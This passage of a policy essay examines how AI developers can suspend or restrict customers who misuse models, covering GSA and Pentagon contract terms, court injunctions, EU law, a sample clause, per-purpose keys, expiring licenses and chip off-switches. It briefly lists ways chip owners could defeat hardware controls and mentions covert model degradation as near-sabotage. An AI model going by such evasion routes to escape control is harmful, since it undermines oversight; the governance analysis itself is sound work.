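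The US government considered similar terms for its civilian agencies. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies, and it would have overridden any conflicting terms. The government would have kept a right to suspend its own use. Suppliers' staff could have looked at government data only where strictly required to provide the service or respond to an incident. Developers would have lost much of their ability to detect misuse, as well as their right to act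 on it.

GSA's June revision kept the license irrevocable but limited the government's use of the model to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, as the law firm Venable explains in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also dropped the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Under the March draft, an agency that bought a model to summarize letters from the public could also have used it to build files on the people who wrote them, if that was lawful. The agency would have needed a contract that covered this second use under the June draft. A developer could therefore protect itself by describing the work narrowly, although a broad description such as "analytical support" would remove most of that protection.

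After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final clause as a policy that took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. The government can now suspend its use of a model "at any time," according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Will lists no changes to the license, so the June wording may well have survived. The clause still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the changes but thought the clause's wording on objectivity left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

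Even before the AI clause, a developer selling through GSA had limited freedom to suspend an agency's access. Since 2018, GSA's general terms for commercial software have required a supplier that believes an agency is in breach to pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime, unless the government contract itself allows suspension. A right to suspend could therefore be enforceable against an agency if it is in the signed contract, but may not be if it appears only in the developer's usage policy.

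### Contracts for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon went further than GSA's final clause. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth's January 2026 order gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. This language replaces the usage policy with the law. If the insurer's contract had it, the developer could do nothing about refusals that nobody reads, as long as they were legal where the insurer operates. The customer usually decides first what counts as lawful, as at the Pentagon, and any loosening of the law also loosens the limits on use.

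A contract can start from "any lawful use" and add exceptions. OpenAI's agreement with the department allows "all lawful purposes," but OpenAI later announced wording that would rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi quotes Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, who thought the wording was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. But Carson also showed how a determined government lawyer could get around it, by arguing that "surveillance" has a narrow meaning in intelligence law that excludes analyzing purchased records, and that a single search is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring" because it does not continue over time.

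A developer could answer Carson's imaginary lawyer by naming the prohibited act and the data. "The customer will not use the model to search purchased location records for people in the United States" leaves much less to argue about than "surveillance." That wording also covers less, so the customer may find a harmful use that the developer forgot to list.

Microsoft's promise to its European customers shows how a supplier can offer continuity without giving up enforcement. In April 2025, its president, Brad Smith, said that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend cloud services in Europe, the company would contest the order in court. He said Microsoft would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It would also store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a court ever forced Microsoft to suspend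 those services.

The promise covers orders from governments, so Microsoft can still act against a European customer that breaks its terms. An AI developer could make a similar promise to the insurer, which would ease its fear of a government-ordered cutoff, a concern unrelated to misuse. Copying the Swiss backup would be riskier, because a partner that held a copy of the model could run it for a customer the developer had suspended. The developer would have to restrict use of the copy to interruptions caused by a government.

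### When a court can stop a suspension

A customer that has accepted a right to suspend can still ask a judge to stop the developer from using it until the dispute is resolved. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), US federal courts generally consider whether the customer is likely to win its case, whether it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. English courts, following *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), start by asking only whether there is a serious question to try, then consider whether damages would be an adequate remedy and which course risks less injustice. A contract that strongly favors the developer is therefore less likely to be decisive at an early hearing in an English court than in a US federal court.

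The limits on a developer's liability can also work against it. In *AB v CD* (2014), the owner of an online marketplace tried to end a license under a contract that excluded lost profits and capped damages. The English Court of Appeal held that a judge could take account of losses the contract would stop the licensee from recovering, and it upheld an injunction. Anthropic's standard terms contain similar limits. Suppose a developer with such terms wrongly suspended the insurer's claims process for 30 days, and the insurer lost $0.5m a day, or $15m in total. Damages would be capped at $10m, the insurer's annual bill, and the insurer might recover nothing for much of its loss because it could count as lost profit. The insurer could argue to an English judge that only an injunction would protect it.

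A customer that wins an early injunction usually has to promise the court that it will cover the supplier's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. This does little to discourage the insurer, because a developer that has to keep serving it also keeps collecting fees. Policyholders whose claims the model wrongly refuses are the most likely to lose, and they are not parties to the case.

### Laws that protect dependent businesses

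French law limits how abruptly a business can end all or part of an established commercial relationship. Article L. 442-1 of the Commercial Code requires written notice that reflects the length of the relationship and the customs of the trade, and courts may also consider how dependent the other side was. A business that gives 18 months' notice is safe from a claim that it gave too little. For a customer of five years, the 30 days in Anthropic's standard terms could be far too short. The law makes an exception if the other side has failed to perform its obligations, but courts generally expect the failure to be serious. A developer that knew about the insurer's unread refusals for a year and said nothing would struggle to argue that they were serious enough.

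Under section 20 of Germany's Act against Restraints of Competition, a supplier may not unfairly obstruct a business that depends on it, even if the supplier does not dominate any market. A business is dependent if it has no sufficient and reasonable alternative and much less bargaining power than the supplier. Since 2021 this rule has protected large companies as well as small ones. The insurer might qualify as dependent if it has built everything on one model. A developer can still suspend a dependent customer if it has an objective justification, and a published rule that it enforces against everyone would help to show one. Suspending the insurer while tolerating the same conduct by its larger rival would look like discrimination.

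German law also limits how long a developer can wait. Section 314 of the Civil Code lets either side end a long-term contract for good cause, usually after a warning or a deadline to fix the problem, but only within a reasonable time of learning about it. A term stating that delay does not waive a right, like Anthropic's, may not protect a developer that waited too long. A developer that holds off because a customer depends on it can therefore lose its legal right to end the contract as well as its credibility.

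The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives further protection to financial companies, including banks and insurers. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must require the supplier to keep serving the company for an adequate transition period while the company moves elsewhere. The company must also have a sufficiently tested exit plan. An EU insurer that depends on a model to pay claims probably could not accept a contract that offered only 30 days' notice.

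DORA deals mainly with leaving a supplier and does not forbid suspending one process over a breach. Its requirement to test exit plans helps the developer, because an insurer that has rehearsed its exit will find it harder to argue in court that it has no alternative.

The EU Data Act helps customers leave cloud services, and probably many hosted AI services. Since September 2025, customers have been able to start switching with at most two months' notice. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 12, 2027, it cannot charge for switching. These rules may lower dependence, which would make a suspension less harmful and so easier for a developer to carry out. The effect will probably be modest for the insurer, because its data is only a small part of what it would have to move.

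The EU AI Act, by contrast, sometimes requires a developer to withdraw a model. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk AI system that has reason to think the system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that price life and health insurance but does not name those that decide claims. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply.

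A developer under such a duty would have a strong answer to a French or German customer. But both articles concern a faulty or dangerous model, which the developer would usually have to withdraw from everyone, so they would help little against one customer that misuses a sound model. If the insurer turned a general-purpose model into a high-risk system by using it to set health insurance prices, the Act could treat the insurer as the provider, and Article 20 would then apply to the insurer.

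For misuse by a single customer, the developer can therefore rely only on its contract. The broadest suspension clause will often be the wrong choice, because courts and regulators consider how much harm a suspension does and whether the customer had a fair chance to avoid it.

### Choosing the terms

A usage policy can forbid "irresponsible claims handling," or it can require a handler to read every refusal before it is sent. The vaguer rule covers abuses that nobody foresaw, but almost any customer might be in breach of it, which makes enforcement hard to distinguish from hold-up. A developer can use precise triggers for suspension and keep vaguer rules as grounds for a conversation or a decision not to renew. It should also freeze the triggers for the length of the contract, except where the law changes, so that the insurer is not put in breach by a rule written after it had built forty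 processes.

The developer must next decide how much evidence it needs to suspend access. "Reasonable belief," the standard in Anthropic's terms, allows quick action, but an automated alert may be weak evidence. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 processes, of which 50 break a rule. Its software flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. About 100 of the roughly 145 alerts will be false. Such an alert justifies asking for records but not stopping a payment system.

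The insurer has the evidence that matters, so the contract should require it to keep a record of when a handler opened each refused claim and when the handler approved the refusal. The developer could then ask for a sample. Failing to provide one would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove than how a handler dealt with a claim. Claims files contain medical details, which the insurer has good reason not to give to a technology company. It could instead send the sample to an independent reviewer, who would tell the developer only how many approvals were missing.

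Suspension should start with the smallest part of the service that contains the misuse. Since the insurer's breach concerns only refused claims, the developer could stop the model from refusing claims but let it keep paying them. If the breach continued, the developer could suspend the whole claims process, and then the account if that failed too. Customers will prefer this gradual approach, and judges probably will too. The first step may be too mild to deter misuse, so the contract can let the developer skip a step after a repeated breach.

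Notice lets a customer fix an honest mistake before anyone gets hurt. Developers value it too when their own contracts are at risk. ACT (2026), a trade association, asked GSA for a "defined, reasonable cure period" before the government could terminate a contract for non-compliance. The June draft already included written notice and a chance to cure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But notice gives a customer time to hide evidence or, like Alegeus, to get a court order. Some misuse, such as an attempt to build a weapon, should also be stopped immediately.

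A contract therefore needs an emergency exception, but one that is too broad can override the rule, as AWS's right to terminate immediately did in Parler's contract. A narrower exception would apply only where waiting would probably cause death, serious injury or other irreversible harm. The developer would have to explain the suspension to the reviewer within a day.

British construction law offers a working model for fast review. Since the 1990s, either side of most building contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must obey the decision until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. The same legislation lets an unpaid builder suspend work after seven days' notice, and a later amendment made clear that the builder can suspend some of the work instead of all of it. Disputes under an AI contract would need a decision in less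 than 28 days, but the question to be decided is usually simpler.

If the developer agrees to such a review, an outsider could order it to keep serving a use it considers wrong. It might accept that risk for rules that depend on a fact, such as whether a handler read a file, but refuse it for rules on weapons. The review protects the insurer from a developer that invents a breach before a renewal, but the insurer may still distrust a reviewer who depends on AI companies for future work. Both sides should therefore choose the reviewer when they sign the contract and share the cost of the review.

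If the developer ends the contract, a paid wind-down keeps the innocent processes running while the customer moves to another supplier. Suppose the insurer needs seven months to move and pays 25 percent more than usual during that time. On an annual bill of $10m, the developer would receive about $7.3m, of which $1.5m is the premium. Without the wind-down, the insurer could lose more than $1bn. The developer should ask for the money in advance, because a departing customer has little reason to pay its last bills. Critics may object that the developer still earns money from a customer it has judged unfit to serve. Keeping the offending process switched off answers most of that objection, unless the customer's whole business is the prohibited use.

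A duty to keep a tested fallback makes both suspension and termination less harmful. Because this is expensive, the contract should limit the duty to processes whose failure would hurt outsiders, and small customers may need an exemption. The customer would have to run each fallback with live work twice a year and send the results to the reviewer. A customer that stopped testing would lose the right to longer notice. The developer could also tell a judge that the insurer had promised to prevent the harm the insurer was complaining about. The judge might still order service to continue, since policyholders did not make that promise.

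Developers are likely to resist liability more than any other term. But a developer that pays nothing for a wrongful suspension has less reason to be careful, and after *AB v CD*, excluding liability also strengthens the customer's case for an injunction in England. The developer could instead agree to pay a fixed sum for each day of a wrongful suspension, based on figures from a rehearsal. Suppose it suspends the claims process for ten days, would owe $0.5m a day if it were wrong, and sees a 5 percent chance of that. Its expected payment is $0.25m, which is small compared with the $10m that acting on the misuse was worth to it in the earlier example. If its liability were unlimited, one mistake could cost it more than it earns from the customer in a decade, and its threat to suspend would lose credibility.

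The same terms must also cover customers who buy through a reseller. If a consulting firm sells the insurer a claims tool built on the model, the developer has no contract with the insurer and may be able to suspend only the consulting firm. Resellers should have to keep their customers separate, pass on requests for records within a day and suspend a single customer when the reviewer allows it. GSA's final clause shows that such requirements are feasible, since contractors must pass it on to subcontractors that handle government data. The clause could also give a reseller conflicting obligations. A firm that has granted an agency an irrevocable license but has only revocable access from the developer will break one contract or the other if the developer suspends access, so it needs to identify the conflict before signing either.

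### A sample clause

The terms might look like this for the insurer's claims process. A lawyer would add definitions and adapt the clause to the governing law.

1. A claims handler will read every refusal that the model proposes before the customer sends it. The customer will record when the handler opened the file and approved the refusal.
2. If the developer has a specific reason to suspect a breach, it may ask for the records of 500 refusals, which the reviewer will choose at random. The customer will send them to the reviewer within two working days.
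3. If more than ten approvals are missing, or the customer does not send the records, the developer may stop the model from issuing refusals. The model will continue to approve payments, and all other processes will continue.
4. The developer will give five working days' notice, and the customer may use that time to fix the problem. The developer may act without notice only if waiting would probably cause death, serious injury or other harm that nobody could repair.
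5. Either side may ask the reviewer to decide whether the developer may act. The reviewer will decide before the notice ends, or within two working days in an emergency. Both sides will obey the decision unless a court or arbitrator changes it.
6. The developer will restore the function within one day of the reviewer confirming that the customer has fixed the problem.
7. If the reviewer finds a suspension unjustified, the developer will pay $25,000 for each day it stopped refusals, or $500,000 for each day it stopped the whole process.
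8. If the customer breaks rule 1 again within a year, the developer may stop the whole process or end the contract. If it ends the contract, it will keep the other processes running for up to seven months, at 125 percent of the usual price, paid monthly in advance.
9. The customer will keep a fallback for every process that pays claims and test it with live work twice a year.
10. Anyone who resells the service will accept these terms and require its own customers to accept them.

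The threshold of ten gaps allows for clerical errors. If handlers forget to record one approval in 200, a sample of 500 should contain two or three gaps, and the chance of finding more than ten is below one in 10,000. If the insurer skips the review for one refusal in 20, the sample should contain about 25 gaps, and the chance of finding ten or fewer is below one in 1,000. The insurer could still fake the approvals, but this would be detectable if a handler appeared to have read thirty files in a minute.

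### The insurer goes to court on day one

Suppose the reviewer finds 140 missing approvals. The developer sends its notice, and the same day the insurer asks a US federal judge for an order against any suspension. The table compares the insurer's chances of getting the order with its chances if the developer had instead relied on terms like Anthropic's and suspended all forty processes.

| What the judge asks | All forty processes, under standard terms | Refusals only, under the sample clause |
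|---|---|---|
| Is the insurer likely to win? | Probably not, since the terms allow it on a reasonable belief | Probably not, unless it can find the missing approvals |
| Would it suffer harm that money can't repair? | It would lose about $5.9m a day and could recover little of it | Hard to show, since handlers can still refuse claims and the contract sets compensation |
| Who would suffer more? | The insurer, by a wide margin | The insurer has to pay handlers to do what it promised |
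| What does the public interest require? | Policyholders are waiting for payments | Payments continue, and a person reads each refusal |

The developer has the wider legal right in the middle column but is more likely to lose there. A judge who sees thousands of unpaid claims may well keep everything running for a week or two while both sides prepare. Under the sample clause, the service is still running on Monday and the reviewer will decide by the end of the notice period, so the judge can reasonably tell the insurer to come back if it loses the review.

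The insurer's best argument is that it cannot find enough handlers in five days. If the model refuses 400 of the 2,000 claims it receives each day, the insurer's staff could read all 400 for now, since they can process 500 a day by hand, though other work would suffer. Each claim takes half an hour, so the insurer would eventually need about 27 more handlers, costing roughly $3m a year. The insurer was saving the same $3m through the misuse, so this cost is a poor argument for an injunction.

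The insurer might also argue that the reviewer is biased or that the sample was unrepresentative. A cautious judge could then grant a short order to allow time to read the papers. The developer should be ready to ask that, if the judge lets the refusals continue, the insurer must have a handler read each one until the hearing. The insurer would find it awkward to oppose a condition it had already accepted in the contract, and the order itself would then end the misuse.

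An emergency suspension would be harder to defend because the developer would have acted before anyone heard the insurer's side, and the judge would have only the developer's word that waiting was dangerous. If the misuse was refusals that no one had read, that argument would probably fail unless people were being denied urgent medical care. A developer that used the emergency exception to avoid a five-day wait could lose the case and owe compensation, and the next judge would have a reason to doubt the developer.

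In Paris or Munich, the insurer would also argue about its dependence. The developer could answer that it had not ended any part of the relationship, that the insurer had broken a specific promise and that it could restore the function within a day. It can give these answers only if it can stop the refusals without stopping the payments. If its systems can only block the whole account, it will have to defend the suspension in the middle column, whatever the contract allows.

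## Building a service that can be cut off in part

Whether a developer can stop the insurer's refusals but keep its payments running depends first on where the model runs and who operates the servers.

### What a developer can see, change and stop

| Deployment | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hosted service | Prompts and answers, unless it has promised not to keep them | The model, its filters and its limits, at any time | One key, one user or the whole account |
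| A cloud company or other reseller | Whatever the reseller passes on | New versions, and any filters the reseller agrees to run | Often only the reseller's access, unless the reseller can separate its customers |
| A dedicated government cloud | Whatever the contract and its staff's security clearances allow | Filters and new versions, if the customer lets updates in | The service, if the developer or its partner operates the servers |
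| A customer-controlled deployment | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Later versions only | Updates and support, but not the installed copy |
| Downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Nothing | Nothing in copies that people already have | Nothing |

A contract can make these typical arrangements better or worse for the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how ready various controls on AI hardware are for use. Cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely, but they cannot do this to a customer that runs its own computers, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

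Resellers can help developers tell individual users apart. Vercel runs a gateway that connects software companies to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a company can attach a code for each user to its requests, which the gateway passes on to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A developer can then act against one user, with whom it has no contract, without affecting the company's other users.

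### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

After delivering copies of Claude to the Pentagon, Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with them. When a reporter asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

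OpenAI tried to avoid that position in its own agreement with the department, which it described publicly on February 28, 2026. The department can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safety systems around the models, including classifiers (programs that look for forbidden requests), and can update them. Engineers with security clearances help the department use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.

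OpenAI says this design lets it independently verify that the department does not cross three "red lines": mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The agreement also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement. OpenAI can therefore refuse to serve the NSA without reducing the rest of the military's access.

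OpenAI said it "could terminate" the contract if the government broke the terms, as with any other contract, but did not expect to. Its public account describes no narrower penalty, such as suspending one office. Running the models in the cloud makes termination physically possible, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) observed that cloud systems are easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. But if soldiers came to rely on the models, a threat to end the whole contract would be as hard to believe as a threat to block all forty of the insurer's processes. OpenAI could much more easily enforce the terms with a classifier that rejects a single forbidden request.

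According to OpenAI, the department let it have more technical control than Anthropic ever had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could not do that, but OpenAI can update the filters on a system in use. Unpublished terms may restrict when OpenAI can make these updates. If they don't, remote control was probably not the department's main objection to Anthropic.

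Outsiders have been unable to check most of OpenAI's claims. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the company had released only snippets of the contract. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet built some of the technical systems it planned to use to enforce its red lines. It also quoted a critic who thought the government could change the policies the contract cites. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the two sides signed. The news site Transformer called OpenAI's assurances on domestic surveillance misleading at best in *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*.

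Documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit raised further doubts. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an amendment dated February 27. Another document described models with "minimal refusal rates." A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the department say that it was a draft and that OpenAI never agreed to the phrase. Neither has published the final text.

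Even full access to the prompts might not reveal a breach. A request to match a list of names against location records may look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters. Engineers with security clearances could ask what the list is for. But the February amendment allows OpenAI to station them at combatant commands to help the military use the system, so the people best placed to notice misuse would also be responsible for keeping the customer satisfied. If they did notice misuse, secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell.

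OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, so a cloud-only model could not power one. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making too, as Bloomberg pointed out, and a weapon can stay connected in flight. By the end of 2025, Russia was fitting attack drones with satellite internet terminals, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026).

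### A separate key for each purpose

If each of the insurer's forty processes has its own key, the developer can revoke one and leave the rest running. OpenAI restricts access to its most sensitive products more narrowly. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval to use its cybersecurity models covers only a particular person or service, for a particular project and model. Customers of the most capable one, GPT-6 Cyber, must also list the internet addresses they will use.

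One key per process is still too coarse for the sample clause, which stops refusals but not payments. The insurer would have to divide its claims process so that it uses one key to ask the model whether to pay and another to have it write the refusal. Revoking the second key would stop the model from writing refusals, but the insurer could still refuse every claim the model did not approve and send a standard letter. No setting on the developer's servers can prevent that, so the developer would still need the handlers' records.

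The insurer could also send the forbidden requests through its mail-sorting key. A developer that can read prompts would notice claims files arriving under the wrong key, but one that sees only billing records might miss the jump in volume.

Separate keys take little work if the customer sets each one up as it adds a process. If the insurer already runs forty processes on one key, its engineers have to find every program that uses that key, then change and retest each one. Separate keys also give the insurer forty secrets to protect instead of one, although a thief who stole one could do less with it.

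Codes for individual users serve the same purpose when a customer's own users might misuse the model. OpenAI asks companies to attach a stable, scrambled code to each user's requests that identifies the user without revealing a name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that this reduces the chance that one person's misuse interrupts service for everyone else. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its cybersecurity models, it may temporarily cut off the whole company unless the company supplies these codes, in which case it may block only the user concerned, after warnings and a review by a person. The codes are optional, but customers that would lose the most from an interruption have the most reason to use them.

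The codes don't help when the customer itself is misusing the service, because the customer assigns them. Mistaken blocks can also be hard to correct. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock a code after blocking it for a clear violation. A user blocked by mistake would presumably need a new code, as would a user trying to evade a ban.

### Access that expires unless renewed

An ordinary key works until the developer revokes it, but a key can also be set to expire every 30 days unless the developer renews it. The developer could renew the insurer's claims key automatically whenever the independent reviewer confirms that handlers are still reading refusals. If the insurer stopped sending records, the key would lapse on a date the insurer had known about for a month, and nobody at the developer would have to offend a large customer by deciding to cut it off.

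Web certificates are moving in this direction. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that certificate authorities and browser makers voted to shorten the certificates' lives. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers voted in favor, and five authorities abstained. The maximum life fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the timetable DigiCert published. By then, an authority will be able to rely on an earlier check of who controls a web address for only 10 days, so nearly every renewal will need a new check.

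The ballot's supporters argued that revocation is unreliable because it requires several parties to act, and they often act late, as DigiCert did in 2024. Browsers enforce expiry dates without anyone else having to act. Shorter certificate lifetimes also speed up a gradual withdrawal. When Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates but honored the old ones, an old certificate could remain valid for more than a year. With a 47-day limit, the last would expire within seven weeks.

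Customers can cope with certificates this short-lived only if software replaces them automatically. Akamai, which sells web security services, estimates that moving from yearly to 47-day certificates multiplies the work by nine, and warns that companies relying on spreadsheets and calendars will suffer outages. Akamai has a commercial interest in that warning, but its figure is plausible because a year contains nearly eight 47-day periods and careful companies renew early.

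The insurer would face the same problem with its keys. Forty keys that last 30 days need about 490 renewals a year. If staff renewed them by hand and missed one in 100, about five processes would stop each year. Software that failed once in 1,000 renewals would cause about one stoppage every two years. A grace period of a few days, in which the old key still works but triggers warnings, would let staff fix most of these failures before a process stopped.

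Key expiry is too slow to be the only safeguard. If a key lasts 30 days and misuse begins at a random point in that period, the misuse continues for 15 days on average before the key expires, so the developer still needs a way to revoke a key early.

Certificates also give their issuers less power than expiring access would give a developer. A website that one authority turns away can usually get a certificate from another the same day, but the insurer would need weeks or months to replace the model. If the developer could refuse a renewal for any reason, the insurer could face hold-up every month. The contract should therefore let the developer refuse renewal only for reasons that would also justify a suspension.

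### Licenses for computers that are offline

A military base may run a model on computers that have no connection to the developer. Researchers have proposed expiring licenses that would work there too, mostly to help governments control powerful chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how such a license could work:

1. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work.
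2. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature.
3. The chip records the license number, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and starts counting down.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until its owner supplies another license.

The owner can request licenses by email and carry them to the chip, which never has to go online. Petrie's example license allows a million billion cycles, enough for about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that Intel has already sold licenses that unlock features of its chips, and that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when its owner turns it off.

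An owner could defeat the scheme by stockpiling licenses, stealing the signing key or tampering with the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making tampering harder by spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, any of which could halt an essential operation. By Petrie's figures, 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the number on an Nvidia H100. Ansari judged in April 2026 that such off-switches still needed research and had no working prototype. Chips already in use would also stay outside the scheme for years, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

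Withholding a chip license is a poor fit for a dispute about one model because it stops everything the chip does, including running other developers' models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure chips that could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices can run them. A developer could combine this with an expiring license for the model alone, but still couldn't tell from the license what the customer was doing with the model. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), chips likewise enforce budgets and dates, while people judge whether anyone has come to harm.

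A military customer might accept such a license if it lasted longer than any likely operation. With 90-day licenses, Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during a battle, but it could have ended the service within three months of learning about misuse. Commanders would need to know how many days they had left, and would probably insist on a reserve.

### Lists of approved users

Sometimes a provider can't identify the people it wants to cut off, but it can identify everyone else. SpaceX faced this problem in Ukraine, where both armies used its Starlink terminals for satellite internet. Ukraine's forces had hundreds of thousands of terminals, while Russian troops had thousands, which they had imported through other countries and registered to front men. The Washington Times (2026) explained that SpaceX could not turn off Starlink in the area without cutting off the Ukrainian forces that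 relied on it.

Ukraine therefore drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest in early February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to February 1 and OSW (2026), a Polish research center, to February 5, possibly because SpaceX acted in stages. SpaceX also began shutting down any terminal that moved faster than 90 kilometers an hour, to keep Russia from mounting them on attack drones.

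The list made legitimate users responsible for registering their terminals. Civilians had to make one free visit to a government service center, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. A Ukrainian unit that failed to register in time would have lost its connection along with the Russians.

Early accounts suggest that the block worked, at least for a while. OSW reported that Russian communications had worsened, and the Institute for the Study of War thought the block was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source on Ukraine's General Staff who said that Russian forces were attacking less in some areas, though the source had an obvious interest in saying so. Kolomychenko expected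 inconvenience rather than collapse because Russian troops still had radios and fiber-optic cables. The troops were also looking for ways around the list, such as recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals, and one investigator thought they might be able to change terminals' serial numbers.

A list of verified Americans might similarly have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for some users in June 2026, when the US ordered the company to exclude foreign nationals. But Anthropic would first have had to check the nationality of a great many people, and many would have resented handing over their documents.

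Approved lists keep out strangers, but the insurer is already an approved customer. A list could still help enforce human review. The service could release each refusal only to a named claims handler who had logged in, and limit how many each handler could approve in a day, similar to Starlink's speed limit. If a careful review takes half an hour, a handler can complete about 16 in a day. A limit of 40 would allow for easy cases, and an account that tried to approve 300 would stop working. The insurer could create accounts for people who don't exist, but it would need at least ten accounts to approve 400 refusals a day, and an auditor could compare the names with the payroll.

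### Slowing the service before stopping it

OpenAI escalates penalties in steps against people who may be seeking dangerous biological or chemical information. It may first delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs extra checks. If a company's requests repeatedly look high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, the company loses access to the model.

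The same approach could put pressure on the insurer, but only if the limit left more claims than staff could process by hand. If the developer limited the model to 1,500 of the insurer's 2,000 daily claims, staff could handle the other 500 and policyholders would notice nothing. At a limit of 1,000, staff could still handle only 500 a day, so a backlog would grow by 500 daily and reach 5,000 after ten days. The developer would need to know roughly which limit would start a backlog. Otherwise, it might choose one that put no pressure on the insurer or did far more harm than it intended.

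Slowing the whole claims process also delays payments as much as refusals, and doesn't end the misuse. If the model refuses a fifth of claims, a limit of 1,500 claims a day would still let through 300 unread refusals. A slowdown therefore suits a customer that is late sending its records better than one that is harming people.

The developer should tell the customer that it is slowing the service, and by how much. Otherwise the insurer's engineers may spend days looking for a fault in their own software. Secretly making a model worse would also be close to the sabotage the Pentagon feared, and customers who discovered it would have reason to suspect the developer whenever the model performed badly.

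### A tested second supplier

To keep a second supplier ready, the insurer's engineers put a layer of software between its processes and the models, so they can redirect requests without rewriting each process. They maintain prompts and tests for both models and send perhaps 5 percent of live cases to the second one all year. For the twice-yearly test, they send it every case for a day.

A backup model from a second developer can fail when the customer needs it. The second developer may not have enough capacity for the full load, or both models may run in the same cloud and go down together. The second developer may also forbid the use that led the first to withdraw access, and if it doesn't, the customer can continue the misuse there.

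A backup also reduces the customer's losses when access is withdrawn, so the insurer and the developer should choose carefully which processes get one. Suppose four of the ten processes that had no fallback in the earlier estimate pay claims. If the insurer backs up only those four, its loss from a 30-day cut-off falls from $200m to about $144m, and policyholders still get paid.

The chance of withdrawal needed to deter the insurer would rise only from 3 percent to about 4. A complete backup that cut its loss to $20m would raise the chance needed to 30 percent. With policyholders protected, the insurer might well raise its estimate of the chance of withdrawal from 2 percent to 5, which would be enough to deter it again.

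The insurer has its own financial reason to pay for the four backups. If each takes a quarter of the time of an engineer who earns $150,000, together they cost $150,000 a year and save about $56m in a 30-day cut-off. They are worth having if the insurer thinks the chance of such a cut-off, from any cause, is more than about 0.3 percent a year.

### When the off-switch is itself a danger

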